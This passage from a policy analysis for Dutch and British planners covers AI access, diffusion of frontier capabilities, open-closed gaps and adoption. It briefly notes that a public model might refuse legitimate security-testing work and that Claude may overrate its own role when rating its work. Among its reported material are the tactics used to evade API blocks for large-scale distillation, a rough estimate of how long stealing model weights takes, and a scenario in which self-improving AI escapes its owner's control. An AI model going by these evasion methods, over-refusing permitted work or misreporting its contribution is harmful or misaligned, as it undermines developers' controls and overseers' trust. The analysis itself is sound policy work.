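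Combining the groups into one number can hide changes in who has access. In an invented example, a planner scores the table's levels from 5 for training a frontier model down to 0 for no use, then adds up the scores of four groups. At first, the Dutch intelligence service, Dutch companies and the Dutch public each score 2 because they rent the best American model, and a criminal group scores 3 because it runs an open-weight model. Later that year, the developer installs a copy of its weights on the intelligence service's own servers, which raises the service's score to 4. It also limits European companies and the public to a version with functions removed, which lowers the scores of Dutch companies and the Dutch public to 1 each. The total is 9 both before and after, so a chart with one line for Dutch access would show no change.

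The total also makes little sense because it adds hospitals' access, which is usually good for Dutch security, to criminals' access, which is bad for it.

GO-Science's scale for "distribution and model access" has some of these problems. At its low end, a few companies and countries monopolise frontier development, closed models far outperform open ones, and high costs and limited releases keep the public from using the best systems. The high end reverses all of these conditions. Take-Off scores 2 out of 5, but the score shows little about who gets which systems and when. In that scenario, the US government gets the best systems first. The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more.

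The Netherlands doesn't belong to the Five Eyes, so in that scenario its intelligence service would presumably get new models only when the public does, about six months behind the frontier. If the length of tasks that models can manage kept doubling every three months, the service's models could manage tasks only a quarter as long as frontier models could. British and Dutch officials could therefore need quite different plans for the same scenario, with the same score of 2.

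Even within one government, people use "access" differently. When Britain's health department adapted the scenarios, it redefined access as the infrastructure and skills needed to deploy AI at scale, and the dependencies that come with them. That is sensible for a health service, which gains little from the right to use a model that its hospitals can't connect to patient records. But a department that had only improved its computer networks could report "better access", and the defence ministry could easily take that to mean Britain had secured better models.

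### Three hard cases

A country that relies on a foreign developer's service has access by the broad definition, and may have the best model in the world while the service is running. One such service was unavailable for about 19 days in June 2026, or 5 per cent of a year. An office that uses AI to translate letters could tolerate that, but a port that relies on it to detect intruders in its computer network probably couldn't, because an attacker could time an attack for the outage.

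How much such a country loses also depends on what else it can use. Customers who lost Fable could still use Anthropic's older models or a competitor's. If an order covered every American developer, they would have only open-weight models and whatever machines they had prepared. GO-Science assumes in its high-adoption scenarios that Britain keeps its access to foreign models, so a British official who tests a policy only against those scenarios could miss the case in which that access ends.

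Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and saw it as further reason for the European Union to secure its own AI. Clingendael had already suggested how the Netherlands could do this. It wants the planned "AI factory" in Groningen, a computing centre for AI, to be part of a connected Dutch and European network that researchers, small companies and public agencies can use on their own terms. It also recommends that European governments buy AI chips and cloud services jointly and favour European suppliers. It says an ambitious Dutch government would raise research spending from 2.23 per cent of national income in 2023 to at least 3 per cent.

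Plans like these would let more Dutch users run models themselves. They would not be enough to produce a European frontier model, and a new computing centre would probably still buy most of its chips from Nvidia. This level of access may be good enough for a hospital that needs reliable summaries of patient notes, but it would be less useful to an intelligence service whose opponents have the best models available.

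A country may have its own copy of a good model, which nobody can revoke, but too few chips to run it for everyone who would use it. If its government has 50,000 staff who would each use a million tokens a day, and its machines produce 100,000 tokens a second, or 8.64 billion a day, it can serve 8,640 people, about 17 per cent of the staff. The government could rent more machines from a foreign cloud company, but it would then depend on someone else's permission.

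A country with few chips may get worse answers as well as fewer. Since late 2024, developers have built models that improve their answers by spending more compute on reasoning before they respond. Pruet and colleagues note that many tasks are impossible for a model at low reasoning effort but achievable with enough computing power. Two countries with identical model weights could therefore have noticeably different capabilities. The one with few chips would have to choose between giving many officials quick, shallow answers and giving a few officials slow, thorough ones. I would count this country as having secure access to a limited supply, and a planner should record the size of that supply alongside the model's name.

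Vetted users of a restricted model get more capability than the public but, in some ways, less security. In November 2026 Anthropic again released one model in two versions. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, while organisations working on cyber defence or biomedical research must apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. The two cost the same, so the obstacle for applicants is approval, not price. By default, Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, though some cyber defence customers can keep an existing exemption. A security agency might hesitate to let a foreign company hold a month's record of the weaknesses the agency had been looking for.

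How much users lose by having only the public version, Fable, depends heavily on their work. On a test of scientific tasks, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 per cent, a difference most scientists would hardly notice. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. But Fable might refuse to do the work of a team hired to test power stations for exploitable software flaws.

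Passing Anthropic's vetting did not secure foreign partners' access to Mythos in June. Some American organisations regained access on 26 June, but four days later Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to restore it to other partners at home and abroad. A vetted foreign partner could therefore wait longer for access than an ordinary Fable customer.

### Measuring access

For each group, a planner could record the best model it can use, how many months that model trails the frontier, which functions are missing, how much the group can use the model, and who could stop the group from using it. Most of these are easy to observe. The amount of use available to a group is harder to observe, and Pruet and colleagues propose two national measures of it.

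National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can keep producing tokens, or some other useful output, at a given quality. Inference means running a trained model. Quality matters because a country could produce an enormous number of tokens from a weak model and still be unable to find a serious flaw in its power grid's software.

Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and when that capacity is ready. A country with plenty of chips might still face a long delay if they are spread among private companies that have their own customers, no secure connection to the armed forces and no contract that covers an emergency. The delay could be shorter in a country that had signed the contracts and given staff security clearances years before.

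Two hypothetical countries, Arland and Borland, can each produce 100 units of AI output a day and redirect 60 of them to defending their networks during a crisis. Arland needs 2 days to make the switch and Borland needs 20. If *R* is the redirected output per day, *T* the length of the crisis in days and *L* the latency, or the number of days the switch takes, the total available for defence is *R* × (*T* − *L*), or zero if the crisis ends before the switch is made.

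| Length of crisis | Arland | Borland |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 480 units | 0 |
| 30 days | 1,680 units | 600 units |
| 365 days | 21,780 units | 20,700 units |

Arland and Borland have the same National Inference Compute throughout. Because Borland starts slowly, it gets about 5 per cent less compute for defence than Arland in a year-long crisis, and none in a ten-day one. To match Arland over 30 days, Borland would have to redirect 168 units a day, which is more than its national capacity. It would do better to keep 20 units always reserved for defence. If the other 40 arrived after 20 days, it would have 200 units in the ten-day crisis and 1,000 in the 30-day one. However, the reserved units would do little for the civilian economy in years without a crisis.

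Capacity would arrive in stages, so a single latency figure could mislead. A country that can redirect a third of its machines overnight and the rest in a month is better prepared for a sudden cyberattack than one that can redirect all of them only after two weeks. Governments could report how much capacity they would have after a day, a week and a month. They would also have to test these figures in exercises, much as armed forces test how quickly reservists turn up.

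Neither measure accounts for permission unless someone carefully defines "a country can deliver". An American-owned data centre near Amsterdam might count towards Dutch capacity because it is in the Netherlands, or not count because its owner answers to American law. Suppose the Netherlands produces 100 units a day, 70 from closed American models and 30 from open-weight models on Dutch-owned machines. If an American company controls the servers running the closed models, a complete cut-off leaves 30 units. If Dutch companies own those servers, engineers could load open-weight models onto them and recover most of the quantity, at lower quality.

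More output doesn't necessarily mean more power. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips, which in a single day could produce several times as much text as all the books ever written. They add that nobody has found a way to turn output on that scale into a fundamental change in national power. A more useful figure for the Dutch ministry would be the share of its essential work it could still do a week after its American supplier stopped serving it.

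## How advanced capabilities spread beyond the leading developers

Abilities that only a few AI developers once had have spread to others, a process planners call capability diffusion. A Dutch ministry can run a capable model on its own machines only because of this spread. The speed of diffusion affects how many countries and companies will have advanced AI in 2030, and how good the ministry's fallback will be if it loses its American supplier.

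Cass-Beggs and da Mota list factors that would raise the number of actors at the frontier and, separately, factors that would lower it. Most factors in each list have a counterpart in the other.

| Matter | More actors at the frontier | Fewer actors at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Governments leave them separate and act against monopolies | Governments nationalise them or force them to merge |
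| Publishing weights | Governments allow or encourage it | None listed |
| Stealing weights | Cybersecurity is weak | Leaders adopt strong cybersecurity |
| Distillation | Outsiders can query the most advanced models through an API | Leaders keep their most advanced models off APIs |
| Inputs | Chips, energy, data, talent and know-how are widely available | Governments limit access to them |
| The leader's own advantage | None listed | One project automates AI research and pulls far ahead, or leaders use AI to sabotage competitors |

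Neither list includes the falling cost of training, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota put among the "other variables" that their scenarios mostly ignore. The omission is significant because costs fall even when leading developers guard their models well and nobody copies them.

The lists also treat anyone who can develop or use the most advanced systems as an actor at the frontier. A company that downloads a frontier model's weights would qualify on the day of release. But if it lacks the chips and engineers to train a successor, it will fall behind again within months.

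### Cheaper training

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. Chip makers offer more computing per dollar, and researchers find algorithms that need less computing for the same result. A budget *i* buys performance of *a*(*h*(*i*)), where *h* converts dollars into computing operations and *a* converts operations into performance.

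The cost of training a model to a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of nearly four each year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic reported matching it for a tenth of the price, which is a fall by a factor of about three each year.

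Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of these savings. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer gets better performance for the same money, including those who were already ahead. Large investors therefore tend to discover new abilities first and have them to themselves for a while before others get them.

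In a hypothetical example, a capability costs $100 million to train today, and the cost falls by a factor of three each year. A company with $5 million can afford to train it once the cost has fallen twentyfold, which takes ln 20 / ln 3, or about 2.7 years. By then, a developer that still spends $100 million can buy twenty times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) as it can today.

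A similar calculation gives the time by which a smaller developer trails the leader. Suppose the follower always spends 1/*R* of the leader's budget and uses the same algorithms, while the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year. The follower has now what the leader had *L* years ago if *G* to the power *L* equals *R*, so:

*L* = ln *R* / ln *G*

If *R* is 20, the follower is 1.7 years behind when *G* is 6 and 4.3 years behind when *G* is 2. In both cases, the follower eventually does everything the leader has done but never catches up.

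Real leaders have had further advantages. Pilz and colleagues note that AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest investors, which increases *R*. Leaders also keep their best methods secret. OpenAI, for example, published details of GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. If a leader's private algorithms are three times as efficient, an *R* of 20 becomes 60, and with a *G* of 6, the lag grows from 1.7 to 2.3 years.

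### Whether slower progress narrows the gap

GO-Science suggests that slower progress may narrow the gap between open and closed models, as happens in both of its slow-progress scenarios. It adds that this isn't guaranteed, and that the gap had recently narrowed even though progress was fast.

With a fixed *R*, slower progress makes the lag longer. The lag would grow gradually, because the follower would still be working through levels that the leader passed when progress was fast. In GO-Science's two slow scenarios, progress slows after 2028. If *G* fell from 6 to 2 for both developers, the lag would grow from 1.7 years to about 2.9 years over the next two years.

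A longer lag doesn't have to mean a bigger difference in ability. The follower has a twentieth of the leader's effective compute throughout, so the difference in ability stays the same if each doubling of compute adds about the same amount. GO-Science also says that a six-month lag matters less when progress is slow. Six months corresponds to a 2.4-fold difference in effective compute at a *G* of 6 and a 1.4-fold difference at a *G* of 2.

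The gap between leading developers and followers could close if extra compute brought diminishing returns. Suppose a model's error rate halves whenever its effective compute rises tenfold. A leader with twenty times the follower's effective compute then makes about 40 per cent as many errors. If the follower gets 10 per cent of answers wrong, the leader gets 4 per cent wrong, and most users would notice. At error rates of 1 per cent and 0.4 per cent, an office drafting letters could use either model. But in a job of 100 steps that must all be right, the follower would succeed 37 per cent of the time and the leader 67 per cent. Diminishing returns would therefore make the two models interchangeable for short tasks long before they did so for long ones.

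The follower could also catch up if only the leader slowed. For example, investors might refuse to pay for the leader's ever larger training runs while a smaller developer's budget kept growing. If the leader's *G* fell to 2 and the follower's stayed at 6, the twentyfold difference would shrink by two-thirds each year and disappear in 2.7 years. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that open-weight developers could sustain such growth. Investment depends on revenue, and closed developers may be able to improve their models directly from users' feedback.

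Copying changes the calculation most, because a copier doesn't have to repeat the leader's spending. If copying each new model takes three months, the follower stays three months behind regardless of *R*. In that case, slower progress reduces the difference in ability, because the leader advances less in three months.

GO-Science's two slow scenarios differ in how well they meet these conditions. In Slow Burn, progress slows partly because of the limits of current model designs and a shortage of specialised data. Both could plausibly hold back leaders more than followers, so a narrower gap makes sense. In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts supply chains and makes compute scarce. That could easily hurt smaller developers more, because the largest companies already own many chips and can outbid others for new ones. GO-Science says the shortage pushes businesses towards open-weight models that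 need less compute. This explains why more people would use these models, but not why they would get closer to the frontier. A planner using that scenario would need to add a reason for the narrower gap, such as widespread copying.

### Measurements of the open-closed gap

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the frontier between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. To measure the lag on each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

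To judge whether an open model had caught up, the researchers recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results. They counted the model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This test is generous and, oddly, less precise scores produce a shorter gap. When the researchers required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average gap rose to six months.

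GO-Science puts the gap at around three months, a figure that appears to come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate covering January 2023 to October 2025. The newer estimate is slightly longer, which weakens GO-Science's remark that the gap has been shortening, although a five-month average may reflect the timing of a few releases.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives more recent figures, based on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, the lag is counted from the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's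 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Kimi's score didn't change over 29 days, so its lag grew by 29 days. Lags measured on release day are therefore shorter than those users typically experience. If a new open-weight model came out every 100 days and each was 64 days behind at release, a user who always ran the latest one would be between 64 and 164 days behind, or 114 on average.

Other methods give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months. Mozilla advocates open models, but its estimated lag is no shorter than Epoch AI's. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, averaged the lag over 18 benchmarks and got just under five months.

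| Source | Measure | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Combined score | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Combined score, near-ties count as catching up | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Combined score, open model must score higher | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| Dborin | Average over 18 benchmarks | Up to June 2026 | Just under 5 months |
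| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Sources agree less about the trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts open models nearly ten months behind in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, and about two to three and a half months behind since. But Raschka puts DeepSeek's next major model, R1, only 130 days behind at its release in January 2025. A trend line that starts with V3 therefore shows open models catching up much faster than one that starts a month later.

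In June 2026, Dborin extrapolated the trend in one index and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He doubted this projection because his average over 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on a related index.

All these measurements probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers haven't seen, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, and public comparisons can't include unreleased ones.

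Other biases can make open models look further behind than they are. Epoch AI tested several open models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup could lower a model's score. General benchmarks are also a poor guide to performance on specialised work, for which users can train an open model further. Pilz and colleagues cite smaller models that beat GPT-4 in fields such as finance despite being much weaker overall. Such a model's general weakness might not matter to a bank.

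A lag measured in months can also fail to show that the leader is pulling away. Suppose again that a follower has a twentieth of the leader's effective compute and is 1.7 years behind. The leader then automates its research, which raises its *G* from 6 to 100. A year later it has more than 300 times the follower's effective compute, but the measured lag is still 1.7 years because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before the jump. A planner who wants early warning of the breakaway that Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe should also track the difference in scores. Epoch AI put that difference at 8 points in early 2026, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

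### How followers copy leaders

If *G* is 6, a gap of four months means that open-weight developers have more than half the leaders' effective compute. More efficient training alone is unlikely to explain this. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 9 per cent of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet it scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5 came out. Pilz and colleagues cite research in which better algorithms for image recognition halved the compute needed every nine months. At that rate, six months of progress would save about a third of the compute, far less than the 91 per cent implied by Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and Moonshot may have found better algorithms or trained its model to do well on the tests, but it may also have benefited from other developers' work.

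Publishing a model's weights is the quickest way to spread its capabilities, since anyone with suitable machines can use them the same day. This depends on a few companies' willingness to publish. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists nine key open-weight releases from January 2025 to July 2026, eight of them from Chinese developers. Alibaba, one of these developers, already keeps some of its models closed. If all the Chinese companies did the same, Dutch users would have to rely on American or European models, and on Raschka's figures the best American one is nearly three months further behind than the best Chinese one. Governments could also intervene, although Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

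Pilz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that efficiency improvements spread mainly when employees changed jobs, because leading developers had stopped publishing them. A new employee can explain a better algorithm but can't bring the chips needed to use it on the same scale. In the earlier example of a leader whose private algorithms are three times as efficient, an engineer who brought them to the follower would shorten its lag by about seven months. Developers can slow this spread by letting fewer staff see the whole method, but this makes it harder for their researchers to work together.

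A follower could catch up with the leader overnight by stealing its model weights. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to a hundredth of that speed, copying would take about nine days, giving security staff much longer to notice. A thief would still need chips to run the model, and the stolen model would fall behind as the leader trained new ones. To stay level, a state would have to keep stealing or learn to build on what it had taken.

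### The dispute over distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, became a diplomatic issue in 2026. In September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the Chinese government probably knew.

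To avoid detection, the companies' developers reportedly shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk and sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that hid who was sending them. When an American company blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. Some requests were meant to make a model reveal its step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training than the final answer alone.

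The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique in AI research, but object to its scale, the deception and the breach of American companies' terms of use. Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

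The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. The advisory calls it the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, and an unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output.

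This is good evidence that Chinese developers use distillation widely, but it doesn't show how much of their models' ability comes from it. A few billion tokens would be a small share of the trillions used to train a large model, but developers could use them late in training, when good examples have the most effect. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the American output, which only the developers could do.

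Whether distillation is the main reason for the small gap matters for American policy. If it is, American developers could widen the gap by hiding their models' reasoning, checking customers more carefully or delaying the release of their best models. If it is a minor reason, these measures would inconvenience paying customers and achieve little. Planners could watch how the gap changes after a leading developer takes one of these steps. They should allow for the time before a model's release, because nobody can distil a model until its developer offers it to customers. If an American company used a new model privately for three months and a rival then took three months to copy it, the rival would be six months behind, but a comparison of public models would show a gap of only three.

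### Chip sales and export controls

The United States began restricting the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and it has both tightened and loosened the rules since. In 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, then let sales resume, and in December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a more powerful one to approved Chinese customers. In November 2026, AsiaOne described American curbs on China's access to chips as tightening. The rules have changed so often in four years that planners would be unwise to assume any version will last until 2030.

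Export controls work by increasing *R*. If they halve the compute available to a follower that had a twentieth of the leader's, *R* rises to 40. The follower's lag then grows by about five months if *G* is 6, and by a year if *G* is 2. The same restriction therefore gains the leader more time when progress is slow. The effect builds gradually, because a country that can't buy new chips can still use the ones it has. Its companies may also buy domestic chips, smuggle in foreign ones or rent computers abroad.

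Distillation weakens the American controls because it reduces the compute a follower needs to reach a given level of capability. Reuters warns that the growing use of distillation could undercut the controls for this reason. The controls would still have some effect, because a Chinese developer with a perfect copy of an American model would need chips to run it.

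## How widely AI is used, and whether use matters more than access

Two countries could rent the same AI model on the same day and get very different results. Officials in one might use it to edit emails, while officials in the other might reorganise hospitals, tax offices and army staffs around it. Adoption is the extent to which people, firms and armed forces use AI in their work. Some scholars expect adoption to affect the balance of power more than who owns the best models. Others think it will matter little once AI can do AI research by itself.

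### Breadth, depth and delegated autonomy

Breadth is the share of people or organisations that use AI at all, and depth is how much of their work it does. Suppose two ministries each have 1,000 staff. In the first, all of them use AI for 2 per cent of their work. In the second, only 100 use it, but for half of their work. AI then does the work of 20 full-time staff in the first ministry and 50 in the second, although a survey that counted users would put the first far ahead.

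Neither number measures delegated autonomy, which is how much an AI system may do without a person's approval. A ministry might let AI draft every decision on benefit claims but not let it send any. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) describes a survey of 1,260 social scientists, of whom 81 per cent had tried chatbots in their research but only 20 per cent had adopted coding agents, which write and run analysis code on their own.

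Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code. In a typical session, the person mostly decided what to do and Claude mostly decided how to do it. Users who knew more about the subject they were working on got more work out of each instruction, so organisations with the same model may differ in how deeply they use it because their staff differ in expertise.

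AI seems to be gaining autonomy in finance. GO-Science cites a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, which examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that let AI systems use outside tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, the institute found more new financial interfaces that let AI move assets or trade, as well as read data. The study wouldn't cover banks' private systems.

Clingendael's "ubiquitousness" axis combines how far AI develops with how widely it spreads, although the first can cause the second. In its scenario of fierce technological competition, rapid advances in agents allow companies to build AI into devices and robots, which makes AI omnipresent. The axis also doesn't distinguish how widespread AI is from how much it controls. Simple AI in every doorbell would count as ubiquitous, although it would control almost nothing. An agency worried about sabotage would care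 much more about the fully automated hospital triage in Clingendael's scenario.

GO-Science removed a similar confusion by scoring labour displacement separately from adoption. Its Augmented Growth scenario scores 4 out of 5 for adoption and 2 for displacement, while Transformation Economy scores 5 and 4. Firms use AI heavily in both, but in Augmented Growth people still supervise most tasks. The adoption score still combines how widely AI is used with how autonomously it acts. Open Frontier gets a 3 because a few digital industries use AI heavily and give it a lot of freedom, but a country where everyone used AI for trivial tasks might also get a 3.

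### How much people use AI now

The available figures measure different things. In the table, the worldwide estimate comes from Pruet and colleagues, the British figures from government surveys that GO-Science cites, and the European ones from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office.

| Group | Share | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|
| World population, early 2026 | About 10% | Using large AI models |
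| British firms, 2026 | About 25% | The firm uses AI |
| Employees of British firms that use AI, 2026 | Under 33% | The employee uses it |
| EU firms with at least 10 staff, 2025 | 20% | The firm uses at least one of several listed AI technologies |
| The same, Denmark | 42% | As above |
| The same, Romania | 5% | As above |

If British firms that use AI were the same size as those that don't, the two British figures would mean that at most 8 per cent of employees used AI. The true share is probably higher, because large firms are much more likely to use it. Nearly all this use is for work done at a computer.

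Estimates of how much people use AI are rarer than estimates of how many people use it, and much lower. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024 and found that almost 40 per cent used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They estimated that it assisted with 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. A government that saw only the 40 per cent figure would have greatly overestimated how much AI had changed work. Both figures are surely higher now.

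A small change in a survey question's wording can affect reported AI use as much as a year or two of growth. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services. In late 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, and the reported share rose from roughly 10 per cent to 17 per cent. A firm that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could now answer yes.

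Developers' own records avoid this problem but cover only their own customers. In September 2025, Anthropic compared each country's share of use of Claude.ai, its chat service, with its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2, so the average working-age Singaporean used Claude about 17 times as much as the average working-age Indian. Yet India has so many people that it was among the five countries with the most total use that Anthropic listed in January 2026. A country where people prefer ChatGPT or a Chinese model would score low however much AI they used.

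Chat records also miss much automated use. People worked together with Claude in just over half of the chat conversations that Anthropic sampled for its January report, but most API requests were for automated work. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. Anthropic (2026) has also begun asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts to estimate how complex users' tasks are, how often Claude succeeds and how much autonomy it has. These estimates come closer than a count of users to measuring the depth and autonomy of use.

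Armed forces publish much less about their use of AI. In December 2025, the US defence department opened a generative AI service, GenAI.mil, to about three million military and civilian staff, but that figure measures access rather than use. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University gives a better indication of how deeply AI is used in her study of an American army corps that used the Maven software to find and select targets. She reported in 2024 that the corps could match the work of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of 2,000. The corps had spent years on exercises to get there, so a unit newly given the same software could not expect the same result.

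### The case that use decides

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz set out his adoption-capacity theory, under which whether armed forces take up an innovation depends on its financial cost and the organisational change it requires. The cost is lower if each unit is cheap and civilian buyers help to pay for development. Change is harder for forces that are old, spend little on experiments or define their main task narrowly.

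Aircraft carriers were expensive and required navies to train and promote a different kind of officer, so few navies mastered them. Suicide bombing cost very little. Several newer groups adopted it, but long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not, a difference that money alone would not explain.

For AI, the theory predicts different obstacles to training a model and renting one. Few states could afford to train a frontier model, however flexible their armies. Producing a long intelligence assessment with a rented one costs a few dollars, so for most armed forces the harder part would be deciding who may act on the assessment and retraining the staff who used to write such assessments. If so, a small, young force could gain more from a rented model than a large force that keeps its old procedures.

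Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in many industries, and need other inventions and new skills before they bring economic gains. He argues that the country that adopts such a technology most widely gains more than the one that leads in inventing it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in advanced chemistry, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries and became the leading economic power. Ding attributes much of the American success to a broad supply of ordinary engineers.

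Ding's theory is encouraging for countries without frontier developers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the EU, India, Japan and other middle powers hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. But Ding's evidence comes from a few industrial revolutions, and in all of them people did the inventing. Even when machine tools made better machine tools, engineers had to design the new ones first.

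In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Each takes time, and adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform economies, because people and institutions change slowly.

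Many of the security officials OpenAI interviewed held similar views. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary, said AI's military impact depended mainly on assimilation, not on the technology. Another interviewee told Pruet and colleagues, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." That person thought officials wouldn't change anything because of AI until they had worked with it.

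Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI may be where electricity was when factory owners had only replaced a steam engine with one large motor. Electric motors provided about 5 per cent of the power for American factory machinery around 1900 and more than half by 1920. The largest gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Maven's effect on the army corps fits this pattern, but it is one case, and its users had reason to view it favourably.

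### The case that access decides

AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), from a website unconnected with GO-Science, sets out the opposing argument. It has four main premises:

1. States fail to agree on a way to prevent the development of dangerous AI.
2. AI automates the key bottlenecks in AI research.
3. The actor whose AI is best at AI research then improves its AI fastest, so its lead grows.
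4. The leader can turn that lead into overwhelming military strength.

If all four hold, an actor's strategically important capabilities all depend on how good its strongest AI is at AI research. The number of Dutch firms that had adopted AI by then would hardly matter. The Netherlands' security would depend on which superpower won, whether that superpower kept control of its AI and avoided a war with its rivals, and how it then treated weaker states. AI Scenarios uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for allying with one superpower and hoping for the best.

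The argument assumes that progress doesn't stall before AI can automate research, and AI Scenarios offers no detailed forecast for a world in which it does. Adoption matters again in that world, partly because it can be dangerous. If American or Chinese companies automate large parts of a middle power's economy, its government loses diplomatic leverage. A country that followed Ding's advice and spread AI throughout its economy could therefore become richer but easier to threaten. In GO-Science's Transformation Economy scenario, adoption gets the highest possible score, yet most of the profits go abroad and Britain depends more on the United States.

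The two sides disagree about whether AI will automate its own research, whether that would widen a lead, and how quickly anyone could turn a lead into power. A failure to agree on limits would not by itself settle these questions.

### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) provides the most direct measurements of automation. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90 per cent of that work, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

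To produce these figures, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records, messages and documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the work on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The obvious weakness is that Claude judged its own contribution. But if it tends to overrate its role, it probably did so in February too, so the increase since February is more convincing than the level.

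Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Writing code is only part of research, and choosing what to try next is harder to automate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, in an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

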